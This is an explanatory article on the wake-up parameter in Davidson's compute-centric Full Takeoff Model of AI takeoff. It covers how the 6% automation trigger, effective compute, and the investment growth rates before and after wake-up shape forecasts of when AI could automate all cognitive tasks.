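# The wake-up parameter in compute-centric models of AI takeoff

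## What the wake-up parameter does in a takeoff model

AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that can do a modest part of human work to systems that can do all of it. Some forecasters have built mathematical models to estimate when that transition will start and how many years it will last. A compute-centric model treats computation as the main driver. In such a model, an AI system can perform more tasks if developers train it with more computation or with algorithms that use computation better. Computation costs money, so the model needs a rule for how fast spending on AI will grow.

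Some modellers expect spending on AI to grow faster once investors, technology companies and governments recognise AI's economic and strategic potential. They call that moment wake-up, and the wake-up parameter is the level of AI capability at which it happens in the model. The best-known example is in the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), a simulation of AI investment, research progress and automation. Davidson (2023) presented the FTM for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* and set the parameter at AI that could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks.

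The research group Epoch AI coded the model, ran the simulations and built a website where anyone can change the parameters, as its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. The code is public in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* repository and takes its inputs from a spreadsheet that users can copy and edit. The FTM is still a reference point, and Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* uses it as one of the benchmarks for an extreme scenario in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030.

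### Effective compute and its three growth rates

Computation is measured here in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. The largest publicly known training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Effective compute also accounts for improvements in algorithms. It is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, measured relative to 2020 algorithms. In Davidson's illustration, one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. An algorithm that halves the computation needed for a given result increases effective compute as much as doubling the physical computation would.

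The FTM rests on an identity:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent on computation

The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates. This holds exactly only for instantaneous growth rates, the g in exp(g × years), which Davidson uses throughout. A quantity with a growth rate of 40% is multiplied by e^0.4, or 1.49, in a year, so it rises by 49%.

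The first part of the full report, *Takeoff speeds report*, gives an example in which spending grows at 30%, computation per dollar at 40% and software efficiency at 40%. These are continuously compounded rates, so they add up to 110% growth in effective compute, which means that it triples every year and grows a millionfold in about 13 years. Ordinary yearly percentages can't be added this way. The same three rates equal yearly rises of 35%, 49% and 49%, which sum to 133%, but effective compute rises by 200% a year.

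Davidson splits the dollars term again, into the world's total spending on computation and the training share, which is the fraction of the world's computing capacity that goes into the largest single training run. World spending can grow only as fast as the industry can build chip factories, while the training share can jump within a few years until it reaches a ceiling, which Davidson put at about 10%. Davidson estimated in 2023 that developers had room to raise the share by three to four orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten), and that by 2030 they would have room for only one or two. With human investment alone, and no help from AI in research, Davidson estimated that effective compute would grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year while the training share climbed and about 0.4 afterwards.

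Wake-up touches every term of the identity. It raises spending on training directly, and it raises the research budgets that improve chips and algorithms.

### What "readily automate" means

The trigger is a level of potential automation. In Davidson's definition, AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their engineering and workflows, and could finish those changes within a year if they prioritised them. AI can readily automate the task if the world also has enough computing capacity to run AI in place of everyone who now does it.

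If people write a billion e-mails a day, for example, AI meets the standard for that task only if there is capacity to run enough copies to write more than a billion e-mails of similar quality every day. The AI does not have to be deployed, so the task would count even if regulators or reluctant employers kept the AI out of every office.

Davidson calculates percentages of tasks by weighting each task according to what people earned doing it in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the human brain does or that a worker could do remotely, so it includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the work with a wrench. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to labour, so AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

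Davidson measures takeoff length as the number of years from that 20% level, a starting point the summary calls "fairly arbitrary", to the point when AI could readily automate 100%. The arrival date is the year AI reaches the 100% level.

The effective FLOP gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20% of them. Davidson's best guesses are 10³⁶ FLOP for all tasks and 10³² for 20%, both with 2020 algorithms, a gap of 4 OOMs. There is little evidence for this estimate. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which suggests 5 OOMs. Comparisons of brain size and ability among people and animals suggested about 2. Davidson considered anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

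### One time step of the model

The FTM advances in small time steps and repeats the same calculation in each. Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives the equations. In outline, each step works as follows.

1. The model multiplies software efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. A preset curve converts that figure into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. The curve passes through 20% at 10³² FLOP and 100% at 10³⁶ in the best-guess case. The model then checks whether there is enough computing capacity to replace the people who do those tasks. There usually is.
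3. Three production functions combine capital, human labour and effective compute, with AI doing the automated tasks and people the rest. One function gives the output of goods and services, and the other two give the research effort on hardware and on software. Research effort then becomes progress: in Davidson's fit to past data, each doubling of cumulative hardware research brings about five doublings of computation per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative software research brings about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.
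4. The model sets the money, people and computing capacity that will go into training and research in the next step, and the cycle starts again.

At the fourth stage, the model applies the wake-up test, which checks whether the share of tasks that AI could readily automate has reached the 6% trigger. Below 6%, human investment keeps growing at roughly its recent pace. Once the share reaches 6%, investment grows faster. Labour and capital in hardware research, for instance, grow at about 17% instead of about 4%. The training share also starts rising towards its ceiling, and a rapidly growing part of the world's computing capacity goes to running AIs that do research.

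This test is abrupt. The difference between AI that could automate 5.9% of tasks and AI that could automate 6% is negligible in every other part of the model, yet it quadruples the growth rate of hardware research inputs. The test also depends only on capability, not on revenue, share prices or actual use of AI. The model therefore cannot produce a boom in AI investment at 2% automation unless the user builds it into the growth rates that apply before wake-up.

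At the trigger, automation itself still raises output only slightly. In a simplified version of the model without capital, Davidson shows that automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x), because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. With unlimited numbers of AIs on the automated tasks, the multiple can reach 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 6% of tasks would therefore multiply output by only 1.06 to 1.20, compared with 2 to 8 for automating half of them.

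Research follows a similar pattern. In the version of the model without bottlenecks, AI's contribution to the growth of software research inputs is the fraction of tasks automated multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100%, then at 6% automation AI adds about 6 percentage points, while people, whose numbers grow at 25% after wake-up, add nearly 24. AI's contribution passes 25 points only when it does about a quarter of the tasks, and Davidson expected bottlenecks to push that threshold somewhat higher. Between wake-up and that threshold, most of the speed-up in progress comes from extra human investment, and the wake-up parameter sets when this period begins.

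Wake-up comes before takeoff, which starts when AI can automate 20% of tasks. Davidson thought this order very likely, since on a naive calculation that much automation would raise world output by a quarter. The model guarantees it by setting the wake-up trigger at 6%. An earlier wake-up can therefore bring the arrival date forward by shortening the years before takeoff. Its effect on the length of takeoff is less direct, because it depends on how far developers have already raised the training share toward its limit when AI reaches 20%.

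### Why Davidson used a switch

The case for a switch started from the gap between investment in AI and AI's potential value. In 2023 Davidson put investment in AI software and hardware at tens of billions of dollars a year. He thought that even AI short of AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional) could add tens of trillions a year to world output. The full report gives rough investment figures of about $20 billion a year for the AI chip market and $10 billion to $100 billion for people working on the most advanced AI software. Even the entire semiconductor industry took in only about $550 billion.

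Governments and chip makers already knew that AI mattered, but Davidson claimed their actions implied that they greatly underestimated how much. He also claimed that the governments of powerful nations, the leaders of large technology companies and the military would correct this underestimate before AGI arrived. They would do so at the latest when AI was producing trillions of dollars of value, and probably much earlier, in response to impressive demonstrations.

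Given that belief, a switch from slow to fast spending growth works better than either of the simpler rules, and it ties the change to something the model already calculates. Extrapolating the spending growth of the 2010s would make the underestimate last indefinitely, even into years when AI was doing a fifth of the world's cognitive work. Applying the faster growth from the first year would start the surge in 2022, before most of the actors had any reason to act.

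The FTM does not explain why anyone invests. Davidson names two ways wake-up might raise spending, AI companies reinvesting their revenue and demonstrations attracting outside money, but models neither in detail and estimates only the overall pace. The model has no profit expectations and no investor who might decide that a training run costs too much. The summary lists this among the framework's limitations, citing "hacky assumptions" about investment before and after wake-up. Later models, including *GATE* (2025), derive investment from an explicit choice about how much to spend.

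The investment figures are out of date. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts capital expenditure by the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. Not all of this spending is for AI, but investment in the field is no longer in the "tens of billions".

### Spending by the calendar: the Bio Anchors forecast

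Davidson's FTM extends Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, the biological anchors report (Bio Anchors). Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution, and trends in machine learning, to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. She then projected when the product of the same three factors (software, computation per dollar and dollars spent) would reach that amount.

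Her spending schedule depends on the date. In her best-guess projection, spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years, a growth rate of 28% a year, until it reaches 1% of US GDP. After that it grows at 3%. Computation per dollar and software efficiency each grow at about 28%, so effective compute grows at 84% a year (0.36 OOMs) at first and at 59% (0.26 OOMs) once spending reaches 1% of GDP. A gap of 4 OOMs would take 11 years to cross at the faster rate and 15 at the slower.

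In Bio Anchors, the spending schedule doesn't depend on what AI can do. Even if a system could do a tenth of all office work, the next year's training budget would stay as projected. In the FTM, spending responds to capability, which changes how the other inputs affect the results. Suppose a user decides that AI is easier to train than Davidson thought, and lowers the requirement for every level of automation. In both models, AI arrives sooner because the same spending meets the lower requirement earlier. In the FTM, AI also reaches the 6% trigger sooner, so faster spending starts earlier and brings the arrival date forward further.

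For a training requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, Davidson compared a Bio Anchors date of 2050 with an FTM date of 2044. The largest source of the difference was help from AI systems short of AGI, which speed up research and raise output. Davidson estimated that this help moved the date about 6 years earlier. Faster growth in the share of world output spent on a training run moved it about 2 years earlier, while other features of the FTM made it later. The comparison understates the shift because the Bio Anchors date is for transformative AI and the FTM date is for the automation of all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar.

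### The 2023 results

Davidson reached the headline figure for takeoff length in stages. A simple calculation with rising human investment and no AI automation gave about 8 years (4 OOMs at an average of 0.5 OOMs a year). The FTM's fuller treatment of human investment, which includes delays and bottlenecks, lengthened this to about 12 years. Letting AI automate research and production shortened it to about 5 years, the headline figure, with every parameter at its best-guess value.

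Epoch AI then ran a Monte Carlo analysis, running the model 10,000 times with parameter values drawn at random from a range. The median takeoff length was 2.9 years and the median arrival date was early 2043, ten years before the Bio Anchors median of 2053. Takeoff was shorter than in the best-guess run for two reasons. The sampling rejected parameter combinations in which AI could already have automated more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, which reduced the typical gap to 3.3 OOMs. The runs also allowed research tasks to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

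In a tenth of the runs, AI could automate everything before 2030, and in at least another tenth it still could not by 2100. Among the runs that reached that point by 2100, the middle 80% of takeoffs lasted from 0.8 to 12.5 years. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis with a median training requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP, which some of Davidson's readers thought more realistic than 10³⁶, the median date for reaching that point moved to 2033.

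The model's published medians also differ between versions. The figures above come from the summary dated 27 June 2023. The web version of *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median arrival date of 2045 and a median takeoff length of 3.6 years.

| Version of the FTM result | Takeoff length | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| Best-guess parameters, June 2023 summary | about 5 years | 2044 |
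| Monte Carlo median, June 2023 summary | 2.9 years | 2043 |
| Monte Carlo median with lower training requirements, June 2023 summary | 1.7 years | 2033 |
| Monte Carlo median, web description | 3.6 years | 2045 |

A two-year difference in the median is small compared with the spread of the runs, but it is as large as the whole effect Davidson attributed to faster growth in training spending. Anyone who tests a new trigger therefore has to compare the result with a baseline from the same version of the model.

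## Choosing the capability level that triggers wake-up

The FTM cannot calculate when governments and investors will recognise AI's value. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson considered one such milestone, AI that makes more than 30% of world leaders realise it will be transformative, and concluded that his framework could not predict it directly. A modeller must first translate the milestone into a quantity that the model calculates, such as the growth rate of world output or the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate. The 6% trigger is one such translation, and setting it requires a judgement about how capable AI must become before people change their budgets.

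Davidson calls 6% his "current best-guess value" but doesn't argue for it in the summary, which also omits conservative and aggressive values for the trigger. He directs readers to a linked list of inputs and to the model's website for ranges and justifications. The full report's chapter on rising investment discusses wake-up at length but doesn't give a percentage.

His other estimates imply that the trigger has to be above the level AI had reached by 2023, which he put at less than 1% of tasks. It should also be below 20%, because he thought wake-up would very likely have happened by then. The midpoint between 1% and 20% on a logarithmic scale is about 4.5%, so 6% is near the middle of that range, but the published argument is equally consistent with 3% or 12%.

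Davidson rejected 5% as the starting point for takeoff because a few one-off successes, such as automating driving, could account for it. The same objection applies to using 6% as the wake-up trigger. If self-driving vehicles supplied most of the 6%, investors would learn that automated transport is profitable, but they might conclude nothing about AI that does research or office work. A forecaster who expects early automation to be this narrow has a reason to set the trigger higher.

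### What 6% of tasks is worth

As a formula, the weighting of tasks by earnings is:

weight of task T = Σᵢ (earnings of person i while performing T) / Σᵢ (earnings of person i)

Suppose ten million people earn $30,000 a year each and spend a fifth of their working time checking invoices. They earn $60 billion a year for that work, or 0.12% of world wages of about $50 trillion. AI that could readily automate fifty tasks of that size would reach the trigger.

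The $50 trillion is Davidson's figure, and Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives the same one. On that basis, 1% of tasks is worth about $0.5 trillion a year and 6% about $3 trillion. For a similar calculation at 20% automation, the *Takeoff speeds report* suggests two corrections. Some of the wages pay for physical work that AI would not take over, which might halve the result. AI might also do the automated work better or in greater volume than people did, which might double it. Applying the same corrections to the 6% figure gives a range of $1.5 trillion to $6 trillion a year.

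AI companies would collect only part of this potential value as revenue, because their customers would keep some of the savings and competition would push prices down towards the cost of computation. Davidson estimated that enough computation to match a human brain already cost about $10 an hour. Spending on a task also tends to shrink as a share of the economy once machines do it cheaply, as happened with growing food.

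The FTM leaves out any delay between developing AI and deploying it, so in the model AI is already doing 6% of cognitive work on the day of wake-up. In reality, it might be doing very little of that work. Davidson cited estimates of $10 billion to $100 billion for the whole AI market in 2023, so the trigger corresponds to a potential value 30 to 300 times as large.

### How much effective compute 6% takes

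The model's curve from effective compute to tasks depends on two inputs, the training requirement for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks and the effective FLOP gap. The code divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale. It places 50% of tasks 4 steps below full automation, 20% at 7 steps below, 10% at 8.5, 5% at 9.5, and the bottom of the curve, which stands for roughly 1%, at 10.5. The stretch from 1% to 20% is therefore half as long as the stretch from 20% to 100%.

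In the best-guess case, with 10³⁶ FLOP for all tasks and a gap of 4 OOMs, the bottom of the curve is at 10³⁰ FLOP and the 5% point at about 4 × 10³⁰. The 10% point is at about 1.4 × 10³¹. The code has no separate point for 6%. A straight line between the 5% and 10% points, with compute on a logarithmic scale, puts it at about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is a twentieth of the requirement for 20% of tasks. If T is the exponent of the requirement for full automation and G is the gap in OOMs, the interpolated value is:

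log₁₀(effective compute for 6%) = T − (9.3/7) × G ≈ T − 1.33G

The *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that a $1 billion training run in 2030 would provide about 2 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP. Davidson expected the largest run that year to cost about $4 billion, and a run of that size would provide a sixth of the effective FLOP that the trigger requires.

Under the formula, raising the requirement for full automation tenfold while keeping the gap the same raises the trigger tenfold. Widening the gap by one OOM while keeping the requirement the same lowers the trigger by a factor of about 21. The table below includes the easier and harder cases for which Davidson published arrival dates.

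| Case | All tasks (FLOP) | Gap (OOMs) | 20% of tasks (FLOP) | 6% of tasks, interpolated (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 10³⁶ | 4 | 10³² | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Easier to develop | 10³³ | 3 | 10³⁰ | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Harder to develop | 10³⁹ | 6 | 10³³ | 1 × 10³¹ |
| Best guess with a narrow gap | 10³⁶ | 2 | 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³³ |
| Only the hardest tasks are harder | 10³⁹ | 7 | 10³² | 5 × 10²⁹ |

In the last row, a user assumes that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, and leaves the 20% level where it was. The 6% point drops tenfold and wake-up comes earlier, even though no assumption about easy tasks has changed. This happens because the code stretches the lower part of the curve in proportion to the gap. Raising the trigger to about 11% in that case would return it to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Anyone who changes the training requirement or the gap should check whether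 the new 6% point makes sense.

According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's best guess was that the stretch from 1% to 20% is at least as long as the stretch from 20% to 100%, but he made it shorter in the lower curve because the longer version produced contradictions. For example, if full automation took 10³⁰ FLOP and the gap was 4 OOMs, AI would have passed 1% at 10²² FLOP. Developers had already done training runs hundreds of times larger than that without AI producing anything like $500 billion a year in value.

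If the two stretches were equal in the best-guess case, 1% would fall at 10²⁸ FLOP and 6% at about 2 × 10²⁹, roughly a $1 billion run in 2030. If effective compute grows at 0.36 OOMs a year, the initial rate in Bio Anchors, getting from the first level to the second takes more than three years. So a choice Davidson made to keep the model consistent has a large effect.

Revenue trends give an even lower figure. The data Davidson found suggested that the value of AI doubled about every two years, while training runs grew tenfold over the same period. If the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP systems of mid-2022 could already have added $500 billion a year, and each further tenfold increase doubled that value, AI would reach 6% of tasks at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson used this method only to set a lower bound for the 20% level. The true figure should be higher, because systems of that time were probably worth less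 than $500 billion a year and the calculation leaves out improvements in software. Still, the lower bound is more than 3 OOMs below the model's value, so the evidence does little to constrain the conversion.

### Other events that could serve as the trigger

Investors and governments may respond to something other than the share of tasks AI could automate, so a model could use one of several other measures to trigger wake-up.

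| Candidate trigger | What it measures | When it would probably fire |
|---|---|---|
| Impressive demonstrations | What AI can do under favourable conditions | Earliest, perhaps years before profitable use |
| Company valuations | What investors expect AI to earn | After convincing demonstrations and before large revenue |
| Automation of AI research | How much AI contributes to its own development | Before AI can automate the same share of the wider economy |
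| Share of all cognitive tasks | What AI could do profitably after a year of adjustment | At about $3 trillion a year of potential value, if set at 6% |
| AI revenue | What customers already pay | Last, if set in the trillions |

Davidson argues that demonstrations could trigger wake-up because the potential returns are large enough to give investors a reason to act before AI earns them. A demonstration can show that AI can do large amounts of cognitive work before any company has reorganised around it. Davidson suggests reading his simple 8-year estimate of takeoff length as describing a world in which nobody deploys AI and developers use it only for demos. Investment in that world still grows fast enough to take AI from a level where it can do 20% of tasks to one where it can do all of them.

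Demonstrations mislead when a task requires reliability. A self-driving car can do well on a chosen route and still fail too often for a taxi company to use. Errors matter less in drafting e-mail, because the writer can fix a bad sentence. Investors who respond to a demonstration may later lose patience and cut their spending. The FTM can't represent that cut, because capability in the model never falls and wake-up can't be reversed once capability passes the trigger.

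Lowering the percentage can also move wake-up only slightly earlier. In the best-guess case, the 6% point is only 0.7 OOMs above the bottom of the curve, which is about two years of growth at the Bio Anchors rate. A forecaster who thinks demonstrations will cause wake-up five years before AI reaches 6% has to change the early growth rates of spending instead.

Anyone can look up valuations daily, but they combine expectations about AI with interest rates, enthusiasm and the prospects of a company's other businesses. A boom in share prices could therefore set off the trigger without any new capability. Valuations are also partly a result of wake-up, since a high valuation lets a company raise more money for training. A model that used them would need an account of investors' expectations, which the FTM lacks.

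Any trigger based on sums of money also needs a clear threshold. Epoch AI called investment commitments of $500 billion, such as OpenAI's Stargate project, "puny" compared with the $25 trillion that was optimal for 2025 in its GATE model. The same commitments look like wake-up when compared with the tens of billions Davidson counted in 2023.

Automation of AI research would matter most to the companies that train the systems, and it would trigger wake-up early. In Davidson's example, AI that could automate 20% of all cognitive tasks might already have automated 40% of those in research. The gap between potential and actual use should also be smaller for AI research, since AI developers can adopt their own systems without persuading customers or waiting for regulators.

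A 2025 update to the model sets the trigger at 20% automation of research. But outsiders see little of this automation. A laboratory might know that AI does a fifth of its research while finance ministries and chip makers do not, so different actors could wake up at different times. This type of trigger fits the spending of AI companies better than that of governments.

Revenue is the hardest of these measures to dispute, but it is a late signal. If the AI market was worth $10 billion to $100 billion and doubled every two years, it would take 10 to 16 years to reach $3 trillion. Faster growth or a lower threshold, such as $300 billion, would shorten the wait. Revenue figures can also overstate the use of AI by counting some of the same money twice, once when a chip maker sells to an AI company and again when that company sells to its customers. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson thought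 that economic measures in general lag behind capability, possibly by a long time.

### When a later trigger makes sense

The case for a trigger above 6% depends on how training is funded. Outside investors can act on potential, but a company that funds its next training run from sales has to wait for customers to buy the product, and deployment may be slow. In the forum discussion of *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, one participant doubted that automation would ramp up as easily as Davidson's report suggests.

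The user can convert a deployment lag into a trigger with the curve. Suppose spending accelerates only when AI is actually doing 6% of cognitive work, and deployment runs three years behind capability. If effective compute grows at 0.36 OOMs a year, AI will move about 1.1 OOMs further along the curve during the lag, to the point where it could readily automate about 17% of tasks. The trigger should therefore be 17%. With a one-year lag, it would be about 9%.

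Davidson expected long lags in much of the economy but not in AI research or chip production, where firms face fewer regulations and don't depend on consumers' trust. He also thought weaker systems would face longer lags than stronger ones. The systems that trigger wake-up are weak by the model's standards, so the lag at 6% could be longer than any that follows it. A later trigger is therefore reasonable for someone who expects revenue to pay for most AI investment, but hard to justify for someone who expects outside investors to keep funding large losses, since those investors don't need to wait for deployment.

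### Estimating a share that nobody can observe

No statistical office publishes the share of tasks that AI could readily automate. The *Takeoff speeds report* says researchers could in principle estimate this share by listing the cognitive tasks each person performs and what they earn from them, then asking whether AI could do each one after a limited amount of engineering. Davidson accepts that this would take many arbitrary judgements.

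Choosing the level is difficult partly because tasks depend on one another. When a company automates one stage of a process, it usually standardises the inputs to the next, so a system that previously could not do the next stage may now be able to do it without having improved. In the FTM, however, whether AI can perform a task depends only on the largest training run. The economy also creates new tasks, but the FTM keeps its task weights fixed at 2020 values, so AI that could automate 6% of the work people did in 2020 might automate a different share of the work they do today.

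Davidson's estimate for 2023, less than 1%, came from the size of the AI market, so it inferred what AI could do from what people already paid for it. If companies are slow to adopt AI, this method's estimate will be too low, and AI might pass the 6% trigger while the estimate based on revenue was still 1%. The alternative is to estimate the effective compute of the largest training run and read the share off the model's curve, but that answer depends on the assumed training requirement and gap. For past years, growth in spending is a better guide to whether wake-up has happened than either estimate.

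Davidson suggests that sceptics who find the percentages meaningless can treat them as an arbitrary scale on which AI improves from its present level to full automation. The model still runs on that reading, but the $3 trillion loses its meaning, and 6% is only a label for a certain amount of effective compute.

The exact percentage matters less if tasks become automatable in bunches. Davidson illustrates this with an economy of 100 basic tasks, in which every job requires 90 of them and a company can't use AI in a job until AI can do 80 of the 90. AI would make almost no difference to any job for a long time, and then it could soon take over parts of nearly all of them. It would pass 3%, 6% and 12% in quick succession, so a forecaster could choose any of them without changing the date of wake-up much.

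### Training runs that cause wake-up

In the FTM, a training run can trigger wake-up only by raising the share of tasks that AI could automate. Real investors and governments may also react to the run itself. An order for several billion dollars' worth of chips shows competitors how much one company is willing to invest, whatever the resulting system can do. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson discusses whether developers should scale up training early, so that there is less room to scale up suddenly when AI becomes very capable. One drawback he mentions is that large runs might themselves trigger wake-up and bring AGI forward by many years.

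The trigger is hard to set separately from the other inputs. The faster training runs grow before wake-up, the more likely they are to draw attention at a low level of automation. A user who raises the early growth rate of spending therefore has a reason to lower the trigger too, and should vary the two together when testing the model.

A single very large training run could also make the choice of trigger irrelevant. Davidson describes one company buying most of a year's output from the chip designer Nvidia or the chip manufacturer TSMC and training a system with a hundred times more compute than any before it. In the best-guess case, a hundredfold increase is exactly what it takes to go from 1% of tasks to 20%. A run of that size starting at 1% would pass every trigger in between at once.

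## Setting spending growth before and after the trigger

The trigger determines when spending speeds up in the FTM. The effect on a forecast depends on how fast each kind of spending grows before and after wake-up, and where that growth stops. The table below collects these values from Davidson's summary and the *Takeoff speeds report*. All the rates are instantaneous and cover only human investment, so they leave out the growth that AI adds as it takes over tasks.

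| Quantity | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up | Plausible range after wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on computation | 6% to 20% (implied) | 22% | 10% to 40% | 10% or 30% of world output |
| Training share | 55% until 2030 (implied), then 0% | 75% | 55% to 450% | 10% of world computing capacity, with 1 to 3 OOMs of room |
| Spending on the largest training run | 75% until 2030 (implied), then the same as world spending | 97%, then 22% | – | 1% or 3% of world output |
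| Hardware research | 4% to 5% | 17% | 8% to 35% | 1% or 3% of world output |
| Software research | 20% | 25% | 15% to 40% | none given |
| Share of computing capacity running AIs that do software research | no rate given | rises quickly | – | about 20% |

The implied rates come from projections in the *Takeoff speeds report*, not from the model's input sheet. Davidson expected spending on the largest run to rise about 400-fold by 2030, from the roughly $10 million that Google's language model PaLM cost in 2022 to about $4 billion. That is a growth rate of 75% a year. He expected spending on discrete GPUs, the separate graphics chips that suit AI training, to rise about fivefold over the same period, or 20% a year. The difference, 55%, is the growth rate of the training share. The low-end rate of 6% for world spending is the growth rate of semiconductor revenue from 2012 to 2020.

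Wake-up affects the forecast only through the difference between the "before" and "after" growth rates, so anyone who changes an "after" rate needs the matching "before" rate, which is in the input spreadsheet for Epoch AI's code. The "before" rates describe the early 2020s, so a run that starts from today's spending needs newer ones.

All these figures measure real inputs. In the FTM, dollars spent on computation stand for the number of chips, and computation per dollar stands for how good each chip is. If AI researchers' salaries double but their number stays the same, software investment in the model does not grow. A user who takes growth rates from company accounts should therefore remove price increases first. Davidson chose this approach because he expected supply to limit growth after wake-up more than willingness to pay would. Nobody could have bought $100 billion of AI chips in 2022,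 for example, since Nvidia's data centre business took in only about $10 billion that year.

After wake-up, world spending on computation grows at 22%, because computation's share of world output grows at about 19% and world output grows at about 3%. If AI raises output growth to 5%, spending grows at 24%. The model's growth rate applies to the share, so entering 22% would count economic growth twice.

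### The burst in the training share

Davidson's 10% ceiling on the training share would allow, for example, a run that used 30% of the world's computing capacity for four months. To see how far developers were from that ceiling, he used an estimate by Drew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn estimated that the world's discrete GPUs could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, or 2 × 10²⁹ including the weaker processors in phones and similar devices. A run at the ceiling could then use 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, compared with a few times 10²⁴ for the largest run of mid-2022.

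That left 3 to 4 OOMs of room, though Davidson thought the capacity figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The 80-fold rise he expected in the training share by 2030 would use up about 2 OOMs. The FTM counts only discrete GPUs in its median case, which leaves about 1 OOM in 2030.

At 75% growth a year, the training share rises tenfold in about three years. The fast growth lasts three years if the share can rise by 1 OOM before reaching its ceiling, and nine years if it can rise by 3 OOMs. During this period, spending on the largest run grows at 22% + 75% = 97%, which multiplies it by 2.6 every year. Once the share reaches its ceiling, growth falls to 22% and spending takes about three years to double.

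Wake-up raises the growth of spending on the largest training run much more if it comes after 2030. Until 2030 the training share is already growing at about 55%, so wake-up only raises spending growth from 75% to 97%. From 2030 the FTM holds the share constant until wake-up, which then raises spending growth from about 20% to 97%.

In the best-guess case, wake-up comes after 2030, because the largest training run Davidson expected that year falls well short of the trigger. A user who assumes AI is much easier to train may move wake-up into the 2020s. Spending growth then jumps by less, but the fast growth can last longer because developers have used up less of their room to increase spending.

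The pause after 2030 is an assumption, and much of the burst depends on it. If developers kept raising the share at 55% a year, they would use up the last OOM in about four years. The share would then already be at its ceiling by a wake-up in 2035, so the largest run would reach the same size without a burst.

### How the rates add up

Effective compute grows at the sum of the rates for spending, computation per dollar and software. If cumulative spending on hardware research has been growing at 5%, the 5.2 doublings of computation per dollar that Davidson estimated for each doubling of research give 26%. Software research growing at 25%, with 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research, gives 31%. Just after wake-up the total is:

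97% + 26% + 31% = 154% a year

Dividing this rate by ln 10, or 2.303, converts it to 0.67 OOMs a year, which Davidson rounds to 0.7. After the burst, the same hardware and software rates would give only 79% a year, or 0.34 OOMs. His figure of about 0.4 fits if hardware progress has sped up to about 40% a year by then, which takes about four years.

The next table shows how many OOMs of effective compute each change at wake-up adds, compared with a world in which the "before" rates continue. The calculation assumes that wake-up comes after 2030, when the training share can still grow by 1 OOM, and it leaves out AI's own contribution to research.

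| Change at wake-up | Extra OOMs after 5 years | Extra OOMs after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Training share rises to its ceiling | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| World spending on computation, from 6% to 22% | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| World spending on computation, from 20% to 22% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Hardware research, from 5% to 17% | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Software research, from 20% to 25% | 0.05 | 0.16 |

In the first five years after wake-up, most of its effect comes through the training share. Faster growth in chip supply has the second-largest effect if supply was growing at 6% before wake-up, but almost no effect if it was already growing at 20%. The chip growth rate before wake-up therefore deserves as much attention as the 22% rate after it.

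Faster growth in software research spending after wake-up matters little because that spending was already growing fast. Even growth of 40%, the top of Davidson's range, would add only about 0.24 OOMs in five years. The return on software research matters much more. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the arrival date would come about three years earlier if each doubling of software research produced 2.5 doublings of efficiency instead of 1.25.

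These figures exclude AI's own research contribution, which multiplies the human one. If extra people and equipment double the research input and AI doubles it again, the total rises fourfold. With 6% of tasks automated, however, AI still multiplies the input by a factor close to one.

### The lag in hardware progress

Hardware research adds little in the first five years because progress in the FTM depends on the industry's cumulative research spending, adjusted for inflation. A budget that has grown at 5% a year for a long time has built up a total equal to 20 years of current spending, so faster growth in the annual budget changes that total slowly.

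Set annual spending at the moment of wake-up to 1, and let t be the number of years since then. If annual spending grows at 17% from that point, the growth rate of cumulative spending is:

e^(0.17t) / [20 + (e^(0.17t) − 1) / 0.17]

The annual growth rate of computation per dollar is 5.2 times the industry's yearly spending divided by its total spending so far.

| Years after wake-up | Growth of cumulative spending | Growth of computation per dollar | Doubling time of computation per dollar |
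|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 26% | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 6.3% | 33% | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 8.4% | 44% | 1.6 years |
| 8 | 10.5% | 55% | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 11.8% | 61% | 1.1 years |
| 20 | 15.7% | 82% | 0.8 years |

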